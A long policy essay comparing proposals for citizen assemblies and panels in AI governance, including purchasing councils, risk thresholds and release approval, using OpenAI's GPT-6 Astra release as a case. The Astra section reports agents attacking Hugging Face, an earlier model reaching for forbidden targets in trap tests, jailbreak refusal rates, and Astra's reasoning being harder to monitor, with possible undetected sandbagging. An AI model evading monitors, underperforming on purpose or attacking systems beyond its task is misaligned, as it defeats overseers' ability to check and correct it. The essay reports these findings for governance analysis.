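The British proposal came out of a one-day event that the University of Edinburgh held on 26 March 2026, which the organisers called a stakeholder assembly. The 99 participants came from central and local government, the NHS, finance, academia, civic society and the wider public, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. They were not a random sample, so their conclusions mainly show what people with a professional interest in AI policy wanted.

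*Governing the Future* (2026), the Edinburgh Futures Institute's report of the event, describes three sessions, on infrastructure, the adoption of AI, and ethics and governance. Experts introduced each session, and participants then moved to 13 tables, each with a different open-ended prompt. Every table wrote three policy proposals on cards, and facilitators sorted the cards and marked duplicates. People at several tables independently asked for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, which the university calls the most significant finding of the day. This agreement is more impressive because the tables had different prompts. However, 13 tables writing three cards each would produce 39 proposals in a session, and the university does not say how many of them asked for an assembly.

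The setting may also have helped, because the participants were discussing public involvement while taking part in a well-run example of it. Oliver Escobar, a professor of democratic innovation, designed the day to show what people can achieve when they have time to deliberate. There is less sign of demand outside the event. A petition to Parliament asked for a national assembly on AI and for the government to be bound to enact all its recommendations. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Presumably most people never heard of it, but a petition with an organised campaign behind it would have done better.

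The university asks for a "sustained and properly resourced" assembly, with itself as institutional partner. It does not propose a size, term of office or budget, or say who would choose the subjects or whether ministers would have to reply. The membership is also unclear. The announcement describes a random sample of the population, while the report includes a continuing role for the people most affected by AI decisions, including children. A draw that mirrors the adult population would give no seats to children and no extra seats to groups such as patients whose hospital uses AI. The organisers would need quotas or a separate youth panel.

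The University of Edinburgh is a doubtful choice of partner because it has taken positions on subjects an assembly might want to examine. In the same report, it asks for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which it hosts, and recommends terms on which companies might use Scottish health data. If the university provided the secretariat, it could be choosing the witnesses who testify on whether it should get that funding. It would be safer for a secretariat answerable to Parliament to run the assembly, and for the university to supply facilitators under contract.

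Much of what the participants discussed, such as NHS Scotland's data and the school curriculum, is the Scottish Government's responsibility, but the university asked the UK Government for an assembly. A British assembly would be advising the wrong government on those subjects. It would be better suited to frontier AI, since the UK Government is responsible for national security and dealings with the large developers. However, the university left national security out of the report, saying it needed separate attention.

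### What British ministers have done instead

Ministers have shown little sign of wanting such a body. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the announcement from 10 Downing Street, sets out four principles for an international agreement. Developers would have to be open with governments and the public about risks, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, but citizens would have no part in the decisions.

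Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Burnham told the UN in September that fundamental decisions on AI were too important "to be left to chance". He was arguing for governments to take charge, which need not rule out an assembly, because an advisory one would leave every decision with ministers.

The government also takes advice from a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met in March and includes people from public services, industry, academia and civil society. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes it as a pilot that advises ministers and individual projects. Tennison chairs the panel and also runs Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel on AI in 2023. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) records that the members of the People's Panel, who came from across England, asked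 for a British system of AI governance "that places citizens" in it. The government instead chose specialists and stakeholders for its advisory panel.

When the government wants the public's considered opinion, it can commission it one subject at a time. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, for instance, used deliberative research alongside polls, surveys and an open call for evidence. Because ministers can commission deliberation when it suits them, they have less reason to fund a standing body that might offer it at times they find inconvenient.

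A standing assembly would also lack an obvious regulator to advise. Britain prefers to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, as the minister Kanishka Narayan explained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Medical regulators, for example, oversee AI in medicine. An assembly with a view on AI in general would therefore have to persuade many bodies with different powers. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. If the government agreed, the same bill could establish the assembly and require the regulator to respond to it.

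### A council to choose model constitutions

Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council would have a narrower task and more power. Small teams inside the companies now write the model constitutions. He does not want Congress to take over, because many Americans think so poorly of it that they would reject whatever it chose. The council's 100 members, randomly selected from across the country, would serve for two years. Before their term, they would spend three months learning the basics of AI and the latest methods of training models to follow a constitution.

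The members would then choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates, without drafting any themselves. A developer would have to adopt one of the three to qualify for federal contracts. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions. Frazier offers this as a sketch and expects others to find flaws in it.

Choosing members by lottery looks feasible. Researchers have convened 40 randomly selected Americans from 21 states for eight days of discussion by videoconference, according to Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*. But a two-year term is a far larger commitment, and Frazier does not say how much members would be paid or how much time they would have to give. If the briefing is full-time, most people with jobs or small children will decline unless the pay is good and the law protects their jobs.

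Choosing three constitutions leaves room for Americans to disagree about values. It also weakens the Council, because a developer need adopt only one and could pick the most permissive. If two of the three required models to refuse to help with mass surveillance and the third allowed it, every developer could adopt the third.

The voting rule would therefore matter a great deal, but Frazier does not propose one. If a bare majority of 51 could choose all three documents, it could exclude any it thought too weak. Under a proportional system such as the single transferable vote, any 26 of the 100 members could secure one of the three places by voting together, because four documents cannot each have 26 votes. Proportional voting is fairer to minorities, but it would let 26 members give every developer an easy option.

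### Who decides what the Council can choose

Frontier developers and "a handful" of non-profit and university research organisations could propose constitutions. Anyone else would need 100,000 electronic signatures. Frazier does not say who would pick the research organisations, or whether a developer could propose more than one constitution.

Suppose the pool held eight candidates: five from developers, two from research organisations and one from a public petition. Of the 56 ways to choose three, only one leaves out every developer. The members would not choose at random, but they would have to reject the developers' work deliberately to keep it off the list. If they chose one company's existing constitution, that company could carry on as before, and the others could copy it.

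CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would check that no submission lacked "key components" or posed undue risks. Frazier insists that CAISI would not select constitutions, but someone has to decide what counts as a key component, and a document that failed the check would presumably never reach the members. CAISI might decide, for example, that a constitution forbidding all military work was a risk to national security. Publishing the criteria in advance and letting the Council vote to readmit rejected documents would limit this power.

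CAISI would probably also compile and vet the briefing materials, which experts in government and industry would write. Frazier makes no provision for critics of government or industry, so the members would spend three months learning from people with an interest in the outcome, including some whose employers had written documents in the pool. The Danish consensus conferences handled this problem better because their lay panels set the questions that the experts had to answer.

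Testing would favour the companies too. CAISI is supposed to evaluate how models trained under each constitution perform. Developers already have models trained under their own constitutions, but somebody would have to train one under a petition, and only a few companies can do that with a frontier model. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the public's principles suggests that the work is possible, but Frazier does not say who would pay for it. Without it, the members would have test results for the developers' constitutions but not for the petitions.

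CAISI could also suggest amendments to the constitutions if it recalled the Council early. An office under the president's control would then screen the candidates, brief the voters, test the models and propose amendments. A small secretariat working for the Council could take over everything except the testing.

### What a developer loses by refusing

No law would oblige a developer to adopt a chosen constitution, so the plan depends on how badly developers want federal contracts. Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business. He also thinks that large firms and non-profits will prefer models that meet the federal standard, which would give developers another reason to comply. He offers no figures for either effect, though a company that earned 2% of its revenue from federal agencies would respond very differently from one that earned 30%.

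Refusal may not be necessary, because Frazier would let developers go on selling models trained to other standards. A company could offer the government one version and everyone else another, and the Council would then govern only the models officials use, not the ones most people use.

A purchasing council would still be worth having, because a model that summarises evidence for a judge can affect people who have never used a chatbot. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026), Frazier's later article with Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that California already gives its employees an AI assistant and that the Los Angeles Superior Court is using AI for research and drafting. States could also try their own purchasing councils before Congress acted.

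Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", already directs US agencies to buy AI models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Frazier and Reddie cite tests by The Washington Post in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only leading models to give neutral answers to policy questions most of the time, while ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of its answers. It remains unclear how far a model can lean before an agency must reject it.

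The order shows that a president can set conditions on government contracts without a new law, but also that a condition means little until someone defines what counts as failing it. A requirement to "adopt" a constitution is just as vague, because a company could publish the text and train its model on it only loosely. A contract would have to specify tests and the consequences of failing them.

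The Council's power also depends on the government being able to do without the product. If one developer had by far the best model for defending federal networks, agencies would ask for a waiver and would probably get it. The Council would then have the least power over the most capable models. It would have no power over a model that a company trained but never offered to the government.

### Scoring models against a citizen panel

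Frazier and Reddie's article proposes another way for citizens to influence federal purchases. Panels drawn by lot would work through hypothetical cases, such as a difficult legal dispute or whether to declare war, and record their answers and reasons. Models would get the same cases and background material. When deciding what to buy, agencies would give a significant preference to the model that came closest to the panel. Frazier and Reddie call this measure public reasoning fidelity. It has an advantage over the Council because it tests how a model behaves, whereas a constitution describes only how its developer wants it to behave.

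A model could not earn full marks by reaching the panel's answer for reasons the panel rejected. But Frazier and Reddie do not say how much the reasons should count. Suppose that, in ten cases, Model A reaches the panel's answer in nine but shares its reasons in only four, while Model B matches the panel on both in seven. If answers and reasons count equally, B wins by 7 to 6.5 on average. If answers count double, A wins by about 7.3 to 7, so whoever set the weights could decide which company got the contract.

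Congress would create a Commission on Public AI Use, housed in CAISI, to run the process. Committees of specialists and members of the public would write the cases and keep them sealed so that developers could not train their models on them. To prevent political capture, Frazier and Reddie would copy the rules of the US Sentencing Commission, which limit any one party to a bare majority, stagger six-year terms and allow dismissal only for good cause. But the Sentencing Commission is in the judicial branch. CAISI is in the executive branch, where the Supreme Court has grown less willing to let Congress protect officials from dismissal.

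Frazier and Reddie argue that the panels are safer because "no one can pack a lottery", but someone has to choose the population from which members are drawn. For models used in immigration cases, Frazier and Reddie want a panel that reflects the communities appearing before immigration courts. A new administration could get different answers by drawing from registered voters instead, without interfering with the lottery.

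The article acknowledges other difficulties. Developers would train models to imitate the public, including its mistakes. On abortion or firearms, an average of opposed opinions would represent almost nobody, so the article proposes testing whether a model can present each side fairly. On a subject such as bank capital rules, the panel would depend heavily on how the committee framed the facts. The article is also tentative about the purchasing preference. By the end, the main purpose is to show officials where a model's reasoning differs from the public's, and they could decide that the difference was justified and buy the model anyway.

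### AIRA

It is not certain who wrote the draft constitution for an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), or when. Its bibliography lists web pages consulted in April 2023 and includes a link through Yale University's library, so the draft may be a university project from that spring. AIRA would have three branches, but only its legislature would be drawn by lot. Six people from each of 195 countries, 1,170 in all, would meet for two weeks and pass rules by a two-thirds vote. A committee of 25 experts, confirmed by the legislature, would enforce the rules, and arbitrators would settle disputes. The draft justifies the legislature's size on the grounds that 1,067 people can represent the world within a 3% margin of error. That figure assumes a simple random sample, so it doesn't apply to a body in which India and Vanuatu have six members each.

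Courts in 172 countries can enforce arbitrators' decisions under the New York Convention of 1958, but arbitrators have authority only over parties that have agreed to arbitration. AIRA's rules could therefore have legal force across much of the world, but they would bind only the companies that had submitted to it. The draft suggests that companies might do so to win customers' trust and to pass difficult ethical choices to somebody else.

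### Persuasion, purchasing power and consent

| Proposal | What would make others comply | Law needed | Likeliest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh assembly | Persuasion | None to convene it; an Act of Parliament to protect its budget and oblige ministers to reply | Ministers give it safe subjects and settle frontier AI in the cabinet committee |
| People's AI Constitution Council | Federal purchasing | An executive order might start it; an Act of Congress to make it last | Developers sell agencies a separate model, or agencies grant waivers |
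| AIRA | Companies' consent | None for companies that sign; a treaty or national laws to bind the rest | Companies do not sign |

The Edinburgh assembly would be the easiest to create but also the easiest to ignore. An Act should require ministers to reply to it and let its members choose at least some of their subjects.

The American plan faces a constitutional obstacle that Frazier does not discuss. Under Article II, the president, a court or the head of a department must normally appoint anyone who holds a continuing federal office with significant authority. That rule might well cover Council members, since their choice would bind every agency for two years. Congress could have the commerce secretary formally appoint whoever the lottery selected. Alternatively, the Council could recommend constitutions to the secretary, who could then refuse to adopt them.

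The Food and Drug Administration offers a precedent for bringing lay people into a federal agency. Its patient advisers serve as Special Government Employees, who can keep their outside jobs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*. Congress wrote their programme into law in 2012. However, the patients only advise on decisions, and the agency recruits them through applications and patient groups.

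AIRA would need the most legislation to become what its name suggests. Countries could require companies to accept its rules before selling to their citizens, but the United States would almost certainly refuse. Hughes reports that Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI at the UN in September. A group of smaller countries could still try it if they were willing to lose access to models from developers that refused to accept the rules.

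Purchasing power is the most promising of the three for now, because a government can use it without first creating a regulator. Britain could let an assembly set conditions for the AI contracts of the NHS in England. The NHS is a large buyer, and the Edinburgh participants came back to uses in health more often than to almost any others. An assembly could decide, for instance, that a hospital must be able to explain to a patient how a model affected a diagnosis, and officials could turn that condition into a test that suppliers have to pass.

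## Citizen panels that set acceptable risk or approve releases

A purchasing condition affects only the models that a government buys. A law could give citizens influence over every frontier model by letting them set in advance how much risk a developer may impose on the public, or by letting them decide whether a developer may release a particular model. An assembly could spend months on a general limit without seeing any secret test results, while a release panel would have to judge one model's results as its developer waited.

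Several proposals would have citizens set the limit on acceptable risk. One Project would assign this to the citizens in GAIA, its proposed global assembly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay of August 2026, also proposes that assemblies judge how much risk a society is prepared to bear. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set limits, but suggest that regulators could consult the public.

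Plans for approving releases are much less developed. Under the plans for Frazier's council, GAIA and AIRA, citizens would not rule on individual models. The closest working example is the British authority that licenses embryo research, which has a lay majority.

### A limit for accidents that kill many people

A panel on acceptable risk would have to choose how likely an accident of a given size may be, as regulators already do in industrial safety. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, holds that an accident killing 50 or more people at once should have a chance of less than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and later withdrew, says that Britain had adopted no other criterion for the risk of accidents that kill many people.

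That limit covers only one size of accident. To extend it to other sizes, somebody has to decide how fast the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. In its guidance, HSE assumes that it falls in proportion, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A stricter rule could use the square of the deaths, so the same accident would have to be 100 times rarer. For an accident that kills *N* people or more, the proportional rule permits a yearly frequency of 1/5,000 × (50/*N*), and the squared rule permits 1/5,000 × (50/*N*)².

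| Deaths | Permitted chance per year, proportional rule | Permitted chance per year, squared rule | How much stricter the squared rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | The same |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 20 times |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion | 2,000 times |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 20,000 times |

Under the proportional rule, the number of deaths multiplied by the permitted frequency is always 0.01 a year, so a death has the same weight whether people die together or separately. The squared rule gives extra weight to deaths that happen together. Someone might prefer it because a disaster that killed a million people would also wreck the hospitals, government and economy that the survivors depended on. A supporter of the proportional rule could reply that it makes little sense to spend far more on preventing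 a death in a catastrophe than on preventing one in an ordinary accident.

Choosing between the rules is a value judgment that no measurement can settle, though evidence can help with parts of the argument, such as how quickly an economy recovers. The probability of a given accident is a factual question that experts can get right or wrong, and the public has no special authority on it.

In Britain, officials have mostly made the value judgment. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance in which they say "we believe it is right" to take account of many people dying at once. But the guidance for inspectors says researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and tells them to rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

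HSE has asked the public about such matters. It received more than 150 responses to a draft of *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the policy document that contains the limit, but many came from organisations on behalf of interested parties. It also paid for the research in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, in which people gave their views, as citizens, on the principles behind life-saving decisions. Many experts thought that people would not understand numerical risks, and some thought that people wanted to hear that there was no risk. HSE disagreed and argued that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. A panel chosen by lot would go further than asking the public for its views, because the panel's members would choose the rule themselves.

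They would also have to say whether the limit applied to each model or to all models together. HSE applies its limit to one site at a time. If 20 AI models each had a 1 in 100 million chance a year of killing a million people, the combined chance would be about 1 in 5 million. A panel worried about the combined risk would need a limit for the whole industry and a way to divide it among developers.

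A risk limit also needs a consequence for exceeding it. When HSE estimated the risks around roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded the criterion, but its policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk purely because it could kill many people at once. A panel could instead set two limits, as British nuclear regulators do. They consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between the two, the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires a company to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's guidance mentions a suggestion that companies should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit when the risk is high. A panel could reasonably also have the final say on how much a developer should spend or give up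 for safety.

### How OpenAI sets its thresholds

Frontier developers now choose their own thresholds, and they usually base them on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which a company must add safeguards. None of the three seemed to have a clear *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be.

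OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

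OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but sets no maximum probability, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would accept a remaining risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE's limit, by contrast, specifies both a number of deaths and a frequency.

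The people who apply the framework also belong to the company. A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, advises whether the safeguards are good enough. Senior leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI can change the rules too. It had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), but the 2025 framework dropped that category. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, provided it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Safety experts disagreed about the new version. If citizens set the limit, a company at least could not revise it alone.

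### Why a number cannot decide a case alone

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Suppose a panel chose the proportional rule, which permits an attack that kills at least 1,000 people no more than once in 100,000 years, and experts estimated that ten groups a year would attempt one with a model's help. Each attempt could then have at most a 1 in a million chance of success. If safeguards stopped 99% of the attempts, each remaining attempt could have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance. The developer would then look for the level of ability at which the model would provide that much help.

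The permitted chance depends on a guess about how many groups would try. If the real number were 100 instead of ten, the permitted chance would be ten times lower. Experts would also have to guess how skilled the attackers were and how well society could defend itself. Nobody can list every route to harm from a technology with so many uses. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions about frontier AI but not settle them.

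Waiting for experience would not help, because an observer would need about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance was below 1 in 100 million a year. American aviation rules set a similarly extreme limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for failures that prevent a safe landing, but engineers can test an aircraft's parts separately and learn from millions of flights.

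Suppose careful assessors put the chance that a model would cause a million deaths somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. The proportional limit of 1 in 100 million lies inside that range, so the estimates would support either approving or banning the model. The whole range is above the squared limit of 1 in 2 trillion, so a panel that had chosen the squared rule would have banned the model, perhaps without intending to.

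So the panel would also need a rule for cases where estimates fall on both sides of the limit. It could require developers to show that the risk is below the limit, or let them go ahead unless a regulator shows that the risk is above it. This burden-of-proof rule would probably determine the outcome of more releases than the limit itself. Setting it is a value judgment that people can make without knowing how to test a model.

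### Astra's 27 days

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a release panel would have had to work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

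OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. It still declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

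OpenAI started the release 27 days after its first warning, but a panel could not have used all of that time to judge the evidence, because the results were still preliminary on 7 August. OpenAI published its full account of the tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the day of the release. A panel that received a complete draft on 1 September would have had two days to read it, question the testers and decide.

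### What a panel could have been shown

Lay members would have understood much of the evidence if an expert had explained it. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the browser's normal defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

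Irregular, an outside security company, reported a less clear-cut result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A panel could have asked OpenAI and Irregular to explain in front of each other why their results differed, as lay members do with experts at a consensus conference.

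The evidence on safeguards was also mixed. In a test of tricks for getting forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI set traps modelled on the incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to do badly on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

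Experts can measure how much better Astra follows restrictions and how much harder it is to monitor, but measurement can't settle whether the public should accept that trade-off. A release panel could usefully answer that kind of question, and applying HSE's limit or OpenAI's thresholds would not.

Other questions need even less technical knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute examined how well Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and did not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. A panel could have asked why the release could not wait for those tests. It might then have let the first organisations use Astra and delayed access for everyone else until the institute had finished. The members could have made that decision without settling how dangerous Astra was.

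The most important document was the internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leaders relied on, which was secret and included details that could help attackers. The public summary lists three catastrophes the safeguards are meant to prevent: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It gives no probability for any of them. Panel members would have needed to read the full report under supervision or rely on an independent expert who had read it.

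### A trained reserve pool

Nobody could recruit and train a panel from scratch in 27 days and still leave it enough time to deliberate. The British panel on plant biotechnology needed two weekends of preparation, and organisers must also send letters and wait for replies.

Organisers could set up a standing reserve pool before any developer applied, drawing 120 people by lot, training them, and checking their financial interests and security clearance. For each release, they would draw a panel of 24 from the members available that week. If a third of the pool were free at short notice, they would have 40 people for the 24 seats, enough for simple quotas. With 12 applications a year, members would serve an average of 2.4 times a year.

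In Astra's case, organisers could have drawn a panel on 8 August. Its members could have spent the following weeks learning what "Critical" meant and hearing from testers and critics as results came in. They would still have received the final evidence at the last moment, because a reserve pool shortens recruitment but not testing. The law would need to start the review period only when the developer had handed over a complete file. A ten-day review that started with the system card on 3 September would have run until 13 September. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks for its own safety work, so ten more days would have been a modest further delay. But people defending computer systems would have had to wait too, while attackers could have kept using other models.

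Companies would find it easier to lobby a pool of 120 known people than a new panel drawn from the population each time, and pool members who had approved several models might start to treat approval as routine. Organisers could reduce both risks by announcing each panel just before its hearing and replacing a third of the pool every year.

### What counts as a release

The law would also have to specify which events require a panel. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release began, OpenAI added information to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A panel that had approved the model for chat and coding might have wanted to consider these agents too. OpenAI's framework already covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, so a law could use a similar test. But if OpenAI alone applied the test, it would decide when a panel was required.

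A release panel would come too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and OpenAI says that Astra, which was not involved, could also cause harm during internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. Whether it followed this rule depends on what standard it had specified and when. A panel would need the right to ask about this during development.

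### Four tasks for an assembly

The essay *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* appeared on 5 August, two days before OpenAI's first warning about Astra. It divides governing AI into four tasks and gives citizens a different role in each.

| Task | Citizens' role | How it would have applied to Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values | They decide what society wants and how much risk it will bear | Decide in advance which outside tests a Critical model must complete |
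| Diagnosing a technical problem | None, because it requires speed, specialist knowledge and sensitive information | Experts decide whether Astra is Critical |
| Responding to an emergency | They set limits beforehand, and officials act within them | Officials or the company stop risky work within hours |
| Reviewing what institutions did | They judge whether the institutions acted legitimately | Ask afterwards whether the evidence justified the release |

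The division works well for emergencies. OpenAI reached its conclusion overnight and announced new restrictions the next day, and waiting for an assembly would have made everyone less safe. The division also works for most of the diagnosis, since lay members have little to contribute on whether an attack on one browser and one operating system amounts to an ability to break "many" well-protected systems. But part of the diagnosis is a value judgment about how much doubt should trigger precautions. OpenAI took them when it could not rule out Critical capability, while another company might have waited for proof. An assembly could set that threshold in advance.

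Approving a release does not fit any of the four tasks. It means applying values that people have already stated to one case with incomplete evidence. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, the essay's main example of citizens setting values, resembles this. Its members started with an existing emissions target and worked out fair ways to meet it. Their work is better evidence that citizens can apply a standard to hard choices than that they can choose the standard.

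Values set in advance will also fail to settle some cases. An assembly that met in early 2026 could have required Critical models to respect security restrictions and to be easy to monitor, without saying what should happen if a new model improved on one and got worse on the other. Its members would discover that gap only by reviewing a real case.

A review held after a release can still affect the next one, though it can't undo the first. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. If an assembly reported on Astra within two or three months, its findings could reach the company before the next major launch.

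In a workable system, the assembly would set the limit and the burden of proof, and experts would report whether each model met them. Organisers would call a panel from the reserve pool only when the experts disagreed or the model raised a trade-off that no rule covered. Astra would have qualified because it raised such a trade-off by being better behaved but harder to monitor. It might also have qualified as a case where experts disagreed, since OpenAI and Irregular reported different results against well-protected targets.

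## Powers, funding and independence compared

A panel drawn by lot that could stop the release of an AI model would have more power than most citizens' assemblies, which only advise, as a French assembly on climate policy did. But a California commission that fills more than half its seats by lottery draws electoral districts without needing the legislature's consent.

### Advice: the French climate convention

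President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019. He asked its 150 members, drawn by lot, how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and made 149 proposals. They adopted their final report with 95% of the votes cast (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2020).

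Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "sans filtre" (without a filter). *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), published by Terra Nova, a think tank whose director co-chaired the convention, describes the promise more exactly. The most fully developed proposals would each go to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or straight into regulations. So there were filters from the start, since somebody had to judge which proposals were ready and parliament could amend any bill it received. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep.

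Macron agreed to follow up 146 of the 149 measures, according to *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021). The members held their last meeting by video in February 2021 to score the government's response out of ten. Natura Sciences (2021) reports an overall score of 3.3, with no theme above 4.1. Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response* reports an overall score of 3.7, and 2.5 for whether the response would meet the emissions target.

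A later and more favourable assessment, *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations as written and another 51% in a modified form. But a modification can remove much of a measure's effect. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours, and the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours.

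The marks and the percentages are compatible because they measure different things. The members were judging a bill that parliament had not yet passed, and they cared about the emissions target, whereas the study counted measures over several years. The study also warrants some caution because the European Climate Foundation commissioned it, and Laurence Tubiana, the convention's other co-chair, long led that foundation.

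Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed recommendations. Politicians in Ostbelgien similarly complained about vague proposals. The French members could write detailed recommendations because technical and legal experts helped them, but that help may have made them less independent. *Deliberating on Climate Action* describes constant contact between the members and the steering board, and a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent. Experts advising an assembly on AI would often have ties to developers, so the assembly could vote on the principle of a proposal before any expert drafted the text, and could publish minority opinions alongside it.

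### Binding decisions: California's electoral districts

California's Citizens Redistricting Commission draws the state's legislative and congressional districts. Voters created it by ballot initiative in 2008 and added congressional districts to its work in 2010. Politicians had previously drawn the lines and could use them to protect themselves and their parties.

According to Levitt, a law professor who maintains a guide to American redistricting, three state auditors choose 60 nominees for their analytical skills, impartiality and diversity. Twenty are Democrats, 20 are Republicans and 20 belong to neither party. The four leaders in the legislature may each strike two names from each group, or up to 24 in total. A lottery picks eight commissioners from the rest, and those eight choose six more.

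This lottery prevents the auditors and politicians from hand-picking the first eight members, though it does not produce a cross-section of Californians. The strikes would be dangerous to copy for AI, because developers who could remove eight names in every 20 could probably keep out most of the candidates who had ever criticised them.

A map needs nine of the 14 votes, including at least three from each group, so any two of the four members without a party can block it. The commission nevertheless approved its congressional map in 2011 by 12 votes to 2, and its state legislative maps by 13 to 1.

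The California commission's maps take effect without the consent of the legislature or the governor. The constitutional text in Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019) requires the commission to publish a report explaining the basis for each map. In Ostbelgien, by contrast, parliament must give the citizens its reasons when it refuses their advice.

Opponents can challenge a map in court or collect signatures for a referendum. They tried both after 2011, but they lost in court, and voters kept the commission's state Senate districts in the 2012 referendum. Nobody challenged the 2021 maps in court.

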